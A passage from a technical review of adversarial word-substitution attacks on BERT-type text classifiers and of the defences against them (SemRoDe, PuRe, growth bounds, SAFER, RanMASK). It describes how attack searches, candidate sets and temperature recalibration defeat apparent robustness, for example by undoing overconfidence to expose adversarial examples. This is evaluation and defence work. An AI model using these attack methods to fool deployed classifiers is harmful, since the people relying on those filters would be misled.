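| Punctuation insertions | 36.0 | 34.6 | 51.0 |
| Gradient-guided word swaps | 55.6 | 58.6 | 67.6 |

Changing only the search lowers SemRoDe's accuracy from 39% to about 28%, a larger drop than any change in the training texts' candidate source caused on MR. Formento and colleagues acknowledge the drop and suggest that the model may have learned the order in which TextFooler replaces words. To make the training texts more varied, they propose finding a better search method and using a wider set of substitutions, at different positions and in a different order.

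A simpler explanation for the results under plain greedy search is that it may just be a stronger attack than TextFooler. The undefended model also does worse under it. Its accuracy falls from 13.8% under TextFooler to 10.2%, a relative drop of 26%, compared with 30% for SemRoDe.

In *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), a comparison of search algorithms, beam search changed an average of 7.2% of the words in adversarial examples for BERT on MR, while a search that ranked words by importance changed 9.4%. Ranking could weaken an attack because the search uses swaps on words that looked important at the start but have no damaging substitute. It is then more likely to reach the limit on altered words, or to drift too far from the original sentence, before the label changes.

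The beam search results are better evidence for Formento and colleagues' explanation. Beam search is no stronger than TextFooler against the undefended model but much stronger against SemRoDe. This could also happen if SemRoDe had not learned the order, however. An undefended model often fails after one or two swaps, so following several paths at once helps little. A robust model may fail only after a particular combination of swaps, and beam search is better at finding combinations. Training a SemRoDe model on texts from plain greedy search and attacking it with all three searches would help decide between the two explanations.

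SemRoDe's advantage over the classification loss also depends on the search method. It is 14.8 points under plain greedy search but only 4.6 under beam search, which is within the margin of error.

### The query limit may protect the model

Plain greedy search was a stronger attack on the undefended model than beam search, leaving 10.2% accuracy compared with 15.6%. This is unexpected, because a wider beam should nearly always do at least as well as greedy search. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, says that wider beams find better solutions but take longer.

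The usual limit on queries, 1,000 for a 20-word review, is a likely reason. TextFooler uses 20 queries to rank the words and at most 50 for each word it tries to replace, so attacking six words takes at most 320. Plain greedy search may use all 1,000 on its first swap. Filtering the candidates lowers these numbers, but beam search has to repeat each step after the first for every text in the beam.

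If Formento and colleagues applied the usual query limit here, both searches may have run out of queries on many texts. SemRoDe's accuracy could then fall below 27% with a higher limit, or against an attacker who has a copy of the model and therefore no limit.

The SemRoDe paper also mentions testing particle swarm optimisation, but one column of its results has no heading. In that column, the undefended model reaches 13.6% and SemRoDe 38.6%, almost the same as under ordinary TextFooler. The column could be a reference that uses the ordinary search, so it isn't safe to count it as evidence that SemRoDe resists particle swarm attacks.

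### Insertions and gradient-guided swaps

SemRoDe improves on the undefended model by 10.8 points under character insertions and 15.0 points under punctuation insertions, although it was trained on neither. Both gains exceed their margins of error, which are about six points. The model trained with a classification loss on TextFooler texts shows no gain, so training on attacked texts is not enough by itself to produce the improvement.

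Formento and colleagues see this as support for the idea that attacked texts have their own distribution. The result fits that idea, because an insertion changes the tokens very differently from a synonym but could still push the feature vector in a similar direction. But they didn't measure where the texts with insertions lie. The classification-loss model also had all its layers trainable, so freezing could again explain part of the difference.

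The gradient-guided attack swaps words as TextFooler does, but it chooses them by using the model's internals. It follows HotFlip, an earlier attack that estimates how much a swap would raise the loss L from the gradient at the original word:

estimated rise in L = ∇L · (v_new − v_old)

v_old and v_new are the vectors of the original word and its substitute. One backward pass gives an estimate for every candidate, which makes the attack fast. But the estimate is accurate only for small changes to the vector, and swapping a word usually changes it a lot.

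SemRoDe reaches 67.6% under this attack, 12 points more than the undefended model. This is weak evidence about robustness to attackers with full access in general, because the attack is weaker than TextFooler. None of these attacks exploits the alignment term. For example, an attacker with the model's weights could look for swaps that change the label while keeping the feature vector close to those of clean texts.

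### More candidates and stricter filters

The attacker can also make TextFooler stronger or weaker by changing the number of candidate replacements for each word. With one candidate per word, SemRoDe gives no advantage: its accuracy is 75.2%, compared with 75.8% for the undefended model. Its advantage is 11.6 points with five candidates, 18.0 with ten and 25.6 with fifty.

With more than 50 candidates, the attacker uses words further from the original than any in the training texts. SemRoDe's accuracy drops from 39.4% to 32.6% with 100 candidates, while the undefended model loses less than two points because its accuracy is already low. SemRoDe is still about 20 points more accurate. Both results are the same with 150 candidates, possibly because few words have more than 100 neighbours that pass the other filters.

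SemRoDe helps less when the attack's similarity filter is stricter. Its lead over the undefended model is 25.0 points with the angle limit at π/6, close to the usual setting, and 13.8 points at π/12. At π/24, a similarity threshold of 0.96, the lead is 8.2 points (70.4% versus 62.2%). Much of SemRoDe's benefit on MR therefore comes from resisting swaps that a stricter filter would reject.

Tightening the limit further, to π/48 and π/96, leaves both results exactly the same. This is odd, because a threshold of 0.99 should block some attacks that pass at 0.96. The filter may not apply to some texts, such as very short ones. If so, even the results with the strictest setting include swaps that change the meaning.

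### A test protocol

The tests below start with those that need the least compute and change one part of the attack at a time, which makes it easier to trace a drop in accuracy to its cause.

1. **Train several models.** Use at least five seeds for SemRoDe, for the undefended model and for the strongest competing defence, with the same layers frozen in each. Report every run, because an average can hide a failure like the one on AG News.
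2. **Fix the test texts.** Use all 1,000 or so on MR, and the same 1,000 or more on larger datasets. Check that each model has the same clean accuracy in every test, and save the outcome for each text so that models can be compared text by text.
3. **Repeat the training attack.** Run it on each finished model with the limits used in training. If accuracy is no higher than without a defence, the run has failed and the remaining tests can wait.
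4. **Change the candidate words.** Keep the search and the filters, and try each of the other candidate sources. Then raise the number of candidates per word from 50 to 100 or more.
5. **Change the search.** Go back to the original candidates and run plain greedy search, beam search and one population-based method. Raise the query limit until accuracy stops falling.
6. **Change the alteration.** Try character insertions, punctuation insertions and gradient-guided swaps.
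7. **Combine the changes.** A real attacker can use new words and a new search together, so run plain greedy search with the candidate source that did most damage in step 4.
8. **Count the texts that survive everything.** A text counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. For SemRoDe on MR, the result could be no higher than about 27%, its accuracy under plain greedy search alone.
9. **Check the confidence scores.** Most of these attacks rely on the model's confidence to choose their swaps, so a model with uninformative scores can pass every test above and still be easy to fool.

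## Checking that the measured robustness is real

Accuracy under attack can mislead even after tests against many different attacks. An attack can miss adversarial examples if the model's confidence scores are uninformative. The measure also relies on every swap leaving the correct label unchanged. If a swap changes what the text means, the model may be right to change its prediction.

### How extreme confidence stops an attack

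TextFooler and similar attacks look for word substitutions that lower the model's confidence, so they have little to guide them when that confidence is always close to 100%. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) showed that this extreme confidence alone can make a model look up to three times as robust.

The effect comes from the softmax, which can include a temperature T (unrelated to the one in the Sinkhorn loop):

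p_k = exp(score_k / T) / Σ_j exp(score_j / T)

The temperature T is usually 1. A lower temperature pushes the largest probability towards 1, and a higher one makes the probabilities more equal. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest, so the predicted labels and the clean accuracy stay the same.

Suppose that a positive review has logits of 3 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and that an attacker has two swaps to try:

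| Text | Logits | Probability of "positive", T = 1 | T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 and −1 | 0.982 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ |
| Swap A | 2 and 0 | 0.881 | 1 − 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| Swap B | 1 and 0 | 0.731 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Both swaps | 0 and 1 | 0.269 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

At T = 1, a greedy attack keeps swap B because it lowers the confidence most, then adds swap A and succeeds. At T = 0.01, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the first three probabilities to exactly 1. Neither swap then appears to lower the confidence, so the attack has no reason to keep either and may never try them together. It can still find a single swap that flips the label, because the label remains visible.

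With two classes, only rounding changes the order in which TextFooler ranks the words. In exact arithmetic, the confidence rises with the score difference at any temperature, so the order would stay the same. Raina and colleagues compared TextFooler's word rankings for an ordinary model and an overconfident copy of it, and found an average rank correlation of only 0.29. Many of the words were probably tied.

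### Rescaling without retraining

In the main experiment, Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa-base on Rotten Tomatoes, the film-review dataset that other papers call MR, then rescaled the logits without retraining. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, averaged over three training runs, while clean accuracy stayed at 89.0%. On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.6% to 84.8%.

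Training can have the same effect by accident. The researchers adapted DDi-AT, an adversarial training method from image recognition, and found that it produced a model with almost 100% confidence. They traced this to a step that rescales the gradient for the model's weights to a fixed length at every update. Adding the same step to ordinary training also made the model overconfident, whereas the more common practice of shortening only very long gradients did not. (PGD and FreeLB normalise a different gradient, the one for the word vectors.)

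To remove the effect, an attacker can choose a temperature that brings the model's confidence back into a useful range, search for adversarial examples at that temperature, and submit them to the original model. The table gives percent accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes before and after this calibration.

| Model | Mean confidence on clean text | TextFooler, before | After | PWWS, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
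| Undefended | 97.1 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 |
| Undefended, logits scaled up | 99.98 | 54.4 | 17.8 | 59.3 | 20.5 |
| Undefended, logits scaled down | 50.00007 | 21.0 | 21.9 | 25.2 | 27.6 |
| Undefended, normalised weight gradients | 99.96 | 47.2 | 18.8 | 53.0 | 21.4 |
| DDi-AT | 99.97 | 56.5 | 18.4 | 61.1 | 23.1 |
| PGD, normalised weight gradients | 99.96 | 58.0 | 17.7 | 64.5 | 25.2 |
| PGD, ordinary | 97.6 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

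Calibration removes almost all of the overconfident models' apparent gain in robustness. It fails on the underconfident model, whose average confidence stays at 50% afterwards. A second method, which chooses the temperature by running attacks, lowers that model's accuracy to 17.8% under TextFooler and 20.9% under PWWS.

Testing a defended model on adversarial examples made for the undefended model can overstate its robustness. DDi-AT kept 52.5% accuracy on TextFooler's examples for the undefended model, but its accuracy under attack was only 18.4% after calibration. Overconfidence may hinder an attacker who sees only rounded probabilities, because that attacker can't undo the rescaling. But the adversarial examples still exist, and anyone who can read the logits can find them.

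### Gains that survive

The ordinary defences in these experiments passed the test, although their gains were small. PGD without normalised weight gradients kept its 2-point gain under TextFooler and its 6-point gain under PWWS. Data augmentation with misspelled texts kept 22.4% accuracy under TextFooler, 4.5 points above the undefended model. Adversarial training can therefore produce real robustness without extreme confidence or poor calibration.

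Raina and colleagues also found that raising the temperature during training improved robustness. A higher temperature makes the score differences used in the loss much smaller, so the model must learn larger gaps between the classes' logits to fit the data. On Rotten Tomatoes, training at T = 200 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8%, measured after calibration, and lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 87.6%. Raising the temperature also helped when combined with PGD, FreeLB or ASCC.

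This gain depends on the dataset. Training on all of AG News at a temperature of T = 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%, but with only 10,000 training texts the same temperature raised it from 32.3% to 38.3%. The researchers leave explaining this difference to future work.

### The check as a procedure

1. **Measure the confidence.** Average it over clean and attacked validation texts. For the undefended DeBERTa, it was 97% on clean texts and 86% on texts that PWWS had altered. Values near 100% on both, or near 1 divided by the number of classes, are a warning.
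2. **Calibrate on clean texts.** Find the T that minimises −Σ log p(correct label; T) over a labelled validation set. Raina and colleagues used gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and at most 5,000 steps. Searching over log T would probably work better for underconfident models, whose best temperature lies in the narrow range between 0 and 1.
3. **Search for the most damaging temperature.** Treat accuracy under attack as a function of T and look for its minimum. The curve is roughly U-shaped, so the Brent–Dekker method, which repeatedly narrows an interval around the minimum, can find it in relatively few attacks. The researchers ran this search on validation texts with DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words.
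4. **Attack the test texts.** Run each attack at T = 1 and at the temperatures from steps 2 and 3, then submit the altered texts to the original model. Count a text as robust only if every attempt fails.
5. **Repeat for the undefended model.** The difference between the two results is the gain that survives.

Step 2 needs only predictions on clean texts, while step 3 needs a new round of attacks for every temperature tested. With two classes, a shortcut is to give the attack the difference between the two logits directly, so the difference isn't lost to rounding.

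### Could this explain SemRoDe's gain?

Formento and colleagues do not report a temperature check for SemRoDe. Raina and colleagues did not test any distribution-alignment method, and they list contrastive learning and Nguyen and Luu's manifold defence among the methods that still need to be tested.

The check is important because scaling up a model's logits can improve measured robustness about as much as SemRoDe does, without any alignment. When Raina and colleagues scaled up the logits of an undefended BERT on the same film reviews, accuracy under TextFooler rose by 24.8 points, from 21.0% to 45.8%. SemRoDe's gain with BERT is 25.2 points.

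Other results suggest that rounding isn't the whole explanation. Rescaling BERT's logits raised accuracy under PWWS by 32 points, while SemRoDe trained on TextFooler texts gains only about half as much. Formento and colleagues print two attacks on the aligned model step by step, and TextFooler needed three swaps in one and five in the other. The search they describe accepts a swap if it lowers the model's confidence, so the scores must still have guided the attack on those texts. They also write that the attack checks confidence "at the logit". If it used the raw logits instead of the probabilities, rounding would have hidden little.

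SemRoDe's result under gradient-guided word swaps could also be due to overconfidence. When the model's probability for the correct label rounds to 1, the gradient of the loss rounds to zero, and the attack can't use it to choose swaps. Calibrating the trained model would take minutes, and running TextFooler on it again would show how much of the 25 points remains.

### When the new prediction may be correct

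*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes a review that calls a film "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative. This counts as a successful attack, but many people would also call the new sentence negative.

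Cases like this make an undefended model look worse than it is. In SemRoDe's main test, TextFooler flipped the undefended BERT's prediction on 361 of the 500 film reviews. If the attack also changed the correct label in a tenth of these, about 36 predictions counted as errors would be correct, and the model's accuracy under attack would be about 21% instead of 13.8%.

Word substitutions that change the correct label can make a defended model look more robust than it is, because a model that keeps its old, now incorrect prediction is counted as resisting the attack. Alignment could encourage this mistake if the training texts include substitutions such as replacing "riveting" with "baffling".

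### Asking people about the swaps

Jin and colleagues claim that TextFooler preserves a text's meaning, its grammar and the category that people assign to it. Morris and colleagues argue that asking people whether two long texts are "similar" can mislead, because people may say yes when only a few words differ. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid attack.

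TextFooler's changes to film and business reviews averaged 3.28, and those of GeneticAttack, which searches with a genetic algorithm, averaged 2.70. For half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, reached a harsher verdict by judging individual swaps. They attacked BERT on AG News and short Yelp reviews. For each of four attacks, they showed crowd-workers 100 word pairs without context and another 100 swaps within an 11-word window. The workers rated their agreement that the change preserved the meaning from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

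| Attack | Mean score, words alone | Mean score, in context | Swaps in context scoring above 5 | Estimated valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% | slightly less than 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

PWWS's score drops by more than a point when people see the context, which suggests that WordNet often supplies a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. BAE has the lowest scores even though its limit on sentence similarity is stricter than SemRoDe's usual one. A sentence-similarity filter evidently can't guarantee that a text keeps its meaning, and such a filter is the main safeguard on SemRoDe's training texts.

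The last column is an estimate. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every swap in it is valid, and they compute

share of valid attacks ≈ Σ_i p(i) · qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words and q is the share of valid swaps. With q = 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. With two words the chance is 5.8%, and with three it is 1.4%.

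This calculation treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues believe it overestimates the share of attacks that are valid, partly because people are less likely to accept a text with several changes. But valid swaps may cluster in the same texts. If the swaps in each text were either all valid or all invalid, 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid instead of 4%.

A bigger objection is that their standard is stricter than classification requires. "Fecund" is a poor replacement for "juicy", and a worker might well reject it, but a review that praises a "big, fecund role" is still positive. The estimate that 96% to 99% of attacks fail to preserve the meaning therefore doesn't imply that nearly all of them changed the correct label.

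*TF-Attack* (2024), which introduces a newer attack on language models, tests more directly whether people still assign the correct label to altered text. Ten crowd-workers judged 100 successful examples from IMDB and MR. On IMDB, they labeled 93% of the originals and 87% of the altered reviews correctly. The difference is small, but the sample is also small, and the paper was evaluating its own attack. IMDB reviews are also long, so a few odd words matter little. The similarity score was lower on MR (0.82, compared with 0.93 on IMDB), so the IMDB result may not carry over to the short reviews that supply much of the evidence for SemRoDe.

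People also notice many of the changes. The largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), surveyed 378 participants on over 3,000 texts from three datasets and nine attacks. The participants recognised 60.3% of the adversarial examples as altered by a computer and identified 52.38% of the exact words that had changed. This matters if the attacker wants to deceive a human reader as well as the classifier, but it matters less for a spam or abuse filter, because the recipient can still understand an awkward message.

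### Stricter filters still leave successful attacks

These studies don't show that BERT is safe from word substitution. Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but raised the minimum similarity to match human judgements and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, but some of the remaining successes exposed clear errors by BERT. In "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", changing "film" to "films" turned BERT's prediction from negative to positive.

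Morris and colleagues also found that adversarial training with TextFooler's examples lowered the model's accuracy, while training with the more strictly filtered examples did not.

Hauser and colleagues found a similar pattern when they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between each word and its replacement. On Yelp, the attack success rate fell from 92.2% to 33.3% for PWWS, from 93.5% to 49.5% for BERT-Attack, and from 31.5% to 0.4% for BAE. The limit is still loose, since TextFooler already applies it and most of TextFooler's swaps failed the human test.

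The attack success rates that Formento and colleagues report for SemRoDe make it easier to compare similarity limits. For each limit on the angle between the sentence vectors, the table gives these rates and BERT's accuracy on MR under TextFooler, in percent.

| Largest angle | Equivalent cosine | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, SemRoDe | Success rate, undefended | Success rate, SemRoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
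| π/3 | 0.50 | 13.6 | 38.4 | 84.3 | 55.2 |
| π/6 | 0.87 | 14.0 | 39.0 | 83.8 | 54.6 |
| π/12 | 0.97 | 40.4 | 54.2 | 53.4 | 36.8 |
| π/24 | 0.99 | 62.2 | 70.4 | 28.2 | 18.0 |
| π/96 | 0.9995 | 62.2 | 70.4 | 28.2 | 18.0 |

SemRoDe's lead in accuracy shrinks under stricter limits partly because the attack succeeds less often, which leaves less room for improvement. SemRoDe still lowers the attack's success rate by about a third at every limit. If the filter works as intended, alignment therefore helps about as much against careful swaps as against careless ones.

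The last two rows are identical, which casts doubt on this. At π/96, almost no swap should pass the filter, yet the attack still succeeds on 122 reviews against the undefended model and 77 against SemRoDe. The filter probably skips some texts. If so, these successes come from attacks with no working similarity filter, and they don't show how well either model resists swaps that preserve the meaning.

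Subtracting these successes gives a rough result for the texts the filter does cover. At π/6, 241 attacks succeed against the undefended model and 157 against SemRoDe. At π/12, the numbers are 109 and 81, so SemRoDe still prevents about a quarter of the successful attacks. But that difference of 28 texts, or 5.6 points, is barely larger than its margin of error of 4.9 points, and the frozen layers could also account for part of the difference.

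Even π/12 is looser than the standard that Morris and colleagues derived from human judgements, which Hauser and colleagues give as a minimum similarity of 0.98 between sentences and 0.90 between words. A cosine of 0.98 is an angle of 0.20 radians, so if the sentence encoders are comparable, the sentence standard falls between π/12 (0.26) and π/24 (0.13). A useful test of SemRoDe would apply both the sentence and word limits to every text, however short.

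### Testing whether alignment hides real differences

Before aligning the representations, a developer can check whether the word substitutions have changed the correct labels of the training texts. One group of people would label a random sample of the attacked texts without seeing the originals or their labels, another group would label the originals, and the developer would compare the two sets of labels. With a sample of 200 texts, an estimate that 10% have changed label would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. If the share is high, the developer can tighten the word-similarity limit and generate the attacked texts again.

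Clean accuracy may not reveal that the finished model has learned to ignore a distinction, so the model needs a different test. The developer can write pairs of reviews in which changing one word reverses the verdict, such as "a riveting film" and "a tedious film", and have people confirm both labels. A good classifier should predict different labels for the two reviews. If the SemRoDe model does this less often than an undefended model with the same frozen layers, some of the resistance to attacks gained from the alignment term comes from making the model less sensitive to meaning.

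## Deciding between alignment and other defences

Alignment needs attacked texts to train on and gives no guarantee of robustness, since an attack that nobody has tried may still succeed. Other defences avoid one or both of these limitations by changing the representation without using attacked texts, bounding how far the model's output can move, or averaging predictions over many altered copies of the input.

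### Removing the main direction from each text

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, add a module called PuRe between the encoder and the classification layer. The encoder outputs a table X with one row per token. The module finds the direction v₁ that accounts for most of the table (its first principal component) and removes it from every row:

X ← X − (X v₁) v₁ᵀ

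For example, if a text has two tokens with vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), the main direction is (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). An attention step with no trainable weights then mixes information between the tokens, and the module averages the resulting vectors into one feature vector. Training is ordinary fine-tuning on clean texts. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that vectors spread evenly over all directions leave an attack fewer weak spots.

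With BERT-base on MR, PuRe raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.4% to 25.9% and under PWWS from 13.2% to 31.6%, while clean accuracy stayed at 85.6%. The next best defence in the comparison reached 15.4% under TextFooler. On SST-2, PuRe also did better than training on a dataset with up to four attacked versions of each text.

The removal accounts for only part of the gain. The table shows BERT's accuracy (%) under TextFooler for different versions of the module. MRPC is the dataset of sentence pairs.

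| Version | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Removal only | 10.3 | 7.8 |
| Attention step only | 16.1 | 12.4 |
| Both, exact calculation of v₁ | 24.5 | 3.9 |
| Both, randomised calculation of v₁ | 30.4 | 17.2 |

The standard version uses a faster, randomised method to find v₁. If it draws new random numbers for every query, the same text gets slightly different scores each time, which can mislead a greedy search without making the model more robust. Wang and colleagues suggest that this unpredictability makes the attacker's work harder. With the exact calculation, most of the gain remains on SST-2 but almost none remains on MRPC. Clean accuracy on MRPC also dropped to 75.8%, however, so that training run may have gone badly. Attacking the standard version with scores averaged over repeated queries would show how much of its robustness is real.

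PuRe takes little computation. On MRPC, training took 1.2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and prediction 1.1 times as long.

### Bounding how far the output can move

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, train a model to be less sensitive to its input. For a layer F with input x, they define a Growth Bound Matrix M whose entries satisfy

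|∂F_i / ∂x_j| ≤ M_ij for every permitted x

If an attack changes the input by δ, the mean value theorem then gives

|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|

If a row of M is (0.1, 0.3) and the two inputs change by (0.5, 0.2), the output changes by at most 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11. Training minimises a weighted sum of the classification loss and all the entries of M.

Bouri and Saoud derive M for three architectures. In a convolutional network (CNN), each entry of M is the largest filter weight that connects the input to the output. In S4, a model that reads a text through a chain of linear updates, the slopes are constants. For an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control its memory, the derivation requires bounds on the slope of each gate. They derive no bound for BERT's layers. Their BERT experiment uses a frozen BERT to supply word vectors to a CNN or a BiLSTM, which is an LSTM that reads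 in both directions. The bound therefore covers only the layers after the encoder and does not limit how far a word swap moves the encoder's output, which is the shift that alignment tries to reduce.

A certificate also requires a limit on δ, and therefore a known candidate set. Bouri and Saoud allow the eight nearest GloVe neighbours of each word within a distance of 0.5. A substitute outside this set can move the input beyond the limit used in the certificate. Even within the set, the bound can be very loose for long texts. If a 300-number word vector moves by a distance of 0.5, the absolute changes in its entries can add up to about 8.7. For a 200-word review, the sum could reach about 1,730, so even if every entry of M were 0.001, the bound on one output of the CNN would be about 1.7.

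The penalty also leaves out the final classification layer. In a CNN, halving the outputs of the penalised layer and doubling the weights of the final one would halve the penalty without changing any prediction. Bouri and Saoud use weight decay, which discourages this rescaling. For the BiLSTM, they compute M only for the last step in each direction, so M doesn't cover how changes to earlier words build up.

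Their results are therefore better read as measurements. The 84.3% they call certified robust accuracy on IMDB is the same as their reported accuracy under a particle swarm attack. The measured results are still strong. With the CNN on IMDB, accuracy under PWWS rose from 0.6% to 76.3%, and clean accuracy from 89.7% to 90.2%. Interval bound propagation, a certified method that tracks upper and lower limits through every layer, reached 75.9% under PWWS but only 81.7% on clean text. Training the BiLSTM was also faster with the growth bound, at 25 seconds per epoch compared with 293.

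With frozen BERT vectors, Bouri and Saoud report 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler on 500 IMDB reviews, compared with 45.3% for FreeLB++. Most of their figures for other defences match the benchmark of Li and colleagues, who let the attacker change at most 10% of the words, whereas Bouri and Saoud used TextFooler's default settings. They also don't compare against a model with the same frozen encoder and no penalty, so the effect of the bound is unclear.

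Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a penalty on curvature, meaning how quickly the slopes change. If T_ijk bounds the second derivatives, their result is

|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_j Σ_k T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|

This formula cannot give the tighter certificates they say the method provides, because the first sum is already a valid bound and the extra term is never negative. The formula would be useful if it replaced M with the actual slopes at the original text, which can be much smaller. Penalising curvature may still help training, but only for LSTMs and CNNs with smooth activation functions, because the second derivatives of the usual piecewise-linear CNN are zero almost everywhere.

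The reported gains also depend on which texts each paper includes in accuracy under attack. S-GBT's figure covers only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, while the earlier paper mentions no such restriction. Multiplying the S-GBT results under PWWS by clean accuracy gives the shares of all texts shown in the table.

| Dataset and model | Clean, GBM | Clean, S-GBT | PWWS, GBM | PWWS, S-GBT as reported | PWWS, S-GBT converted |
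|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 90.2 | 79.4 | 76.3 | 80.3 | 63.8 |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 89.6 | 88.4 | 76.8 | 86.1 | 76.1 |
| Yahoo, CNN | 72.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 88.6 | 56.1 |
| Yahoo, BiLSTM | 73.0 | 66.4 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 58.4 |

If the earlier results count all test texts, S-GBT is worse than its predecessor in every row, and also under the two other attacks in the paper.

### Averaging over altered copies

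Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without any knowledge of the model's layers. SAFER makes many copies of a text X and replaces each word with a random member of that word's perturbation set. It then predicts the class c with the largest g(X, c), the share of copies that the model assigns to c.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, prove that a synonym swap can change these shares only slightly if the old and new words have similar perturbation sets. For a word x, let q_x be the smallest overlap between its set and that of any of its permitted synonyms, as a share of the set's size. One can pair the random draws for the original and attacked texts so that they agree at each altered word with probability at least q_x. The model then sees identical copies with a probability of at least the product of these overlaps, so

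|g(X′, c) − g(X, c)| ≤ q_X, where q_X = 1 − Π q_x

The value q_X is one minus the product of the smallest word overlaps, taken over as many words as the attacker may change. The prediction is safe if the correct class leads the runner-up by more than 2q_X. If an attacker can change six words with overlaps of 95%, q_X is 0.265 and the lead must exceed 53 percentage points. If the attacker can change 20 such words, the required lead exceeds 100 points, so no prediction can be certified.

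Ye and colleagues used SAFER to certify long IMDB reviews even when every word could be attacked. This works because they link words through chains of synonyms. If a linked group has no more than K members, all of its words share one perturbation set, so their overlap q_x is exactly 1. Swapping these words then leaves the distribution of randomly perturbed copies unchanged. SAFER therefore builds into the input the invariance that alignment tries to learn in the feature space.

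A larger K makes more groups safe but also allows replacements further from the original meaning. Ye and colleagues measured the effect with a CNN on IMDB:

| K | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.1 | 84.8 | 67.5 |
| Certified accuracy (%) | 65.6 | 77.3 | 81.2 | 80.0 | 65.1 |

With BERT and K = 100, certified accuracy was 87.35%. Because the program estimates g from a sample of copies, each certificate has a small, chosen risk of error, such as 1%. It also covers only attacks that use the same synonym table. SAFER's measured accuracy with BERT on IMDB under TextFooler is far lower. Bouri and Saoud report 9.5%, and the benchmark of Li and colleagues reports 39.5%. These two figures conflict, and the test conditions differ from those of Ye and colleagues, but both suggest that the 87% would not hold against an attacker who can use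 any word.

RanMASK hides random words instead of replacing them, so it needs no synonym list. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies the idea to ranking systems, explains that random masking usually hides at least one of an attacker's few altered words, and that those still visible are usually too few to fool the model. For example, if RanMASK hides 40 of the 44 words in an average AG News item and an attacker has altered five, about 61% of the masked copies show none of them. The share falls to 23% if the attacker has altered 13.

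*MaskPure* (2024) reports RanMASK's accuracy on AG News and its median certificate, the largest number of altered words for which more than half of the texts remain correctly classified. Hiding 40% of the words gave 96.2% accuracy and a median certificate of one word, while hiding 90% gave 91.1% and five words. Both guarantees are well below the 13 words that the usual limits allow an attacker to change.

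*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) treats this loss of accuracy as a serious disadvantage. On AG News, RanMASK's masking rate had to be cut from 90% to 30% to match the clean accuracy of the paper's own defence.

Measured robustness can also exceed what the method provides. In *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023), a model with random masking resisted attacks best with one masked copy of the input and became more vulnerable with more copies. The paper attributes most of the model's robustness to confusing the attack. With one copy, the scores vary randomly from query to query, and averaging over more copies removes that noise. A valid certificate doesn't have this problem because it holds however the attacker searches.

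### What alignment offers in comparison

The next table compares these methods with SemRoDe. Training compute is given relative to ordinary fine-tuning on the named dataset, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| Method | Attacker's words | Type of result | Training cost | Cost per prediction | Clean accuracy | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemRoDe | Not needed, but needs examples from one attack | Measurement | 3.4 times, MR | Unchanged | 85.8%, from 86.0%, MR | BERT, RoBERTa |
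| PuRe | Not needed | Measurement | 1.2 times, MRPC | 1.1 times | Unchanged on MR; 82.2%, from 84.4%, MRPC | BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, small decoders |
| Growth bounds | Needed for a certificate | Bound on one layer; published scores are measurements | 25 seconds per epoch, BiLSTM on IMDB | Unchanged | From a slight gain to a loss of 10 points | CNN, LSTM; S4 for the first version only |
| SAFER | Needed for a certificate | Guarantee for listed synonyms | About 1.1 times, MRPC, without building the lists | One model run per copy | 86.3%, from 85.6%, BERT on MR; falls when K is large | CNN, BERT |
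| RanMASK | Not needed | Guarantee for a few altered words | Retraining on masked texts | One model run per copy | 91.1% to 96.2%, AG News | BERT |

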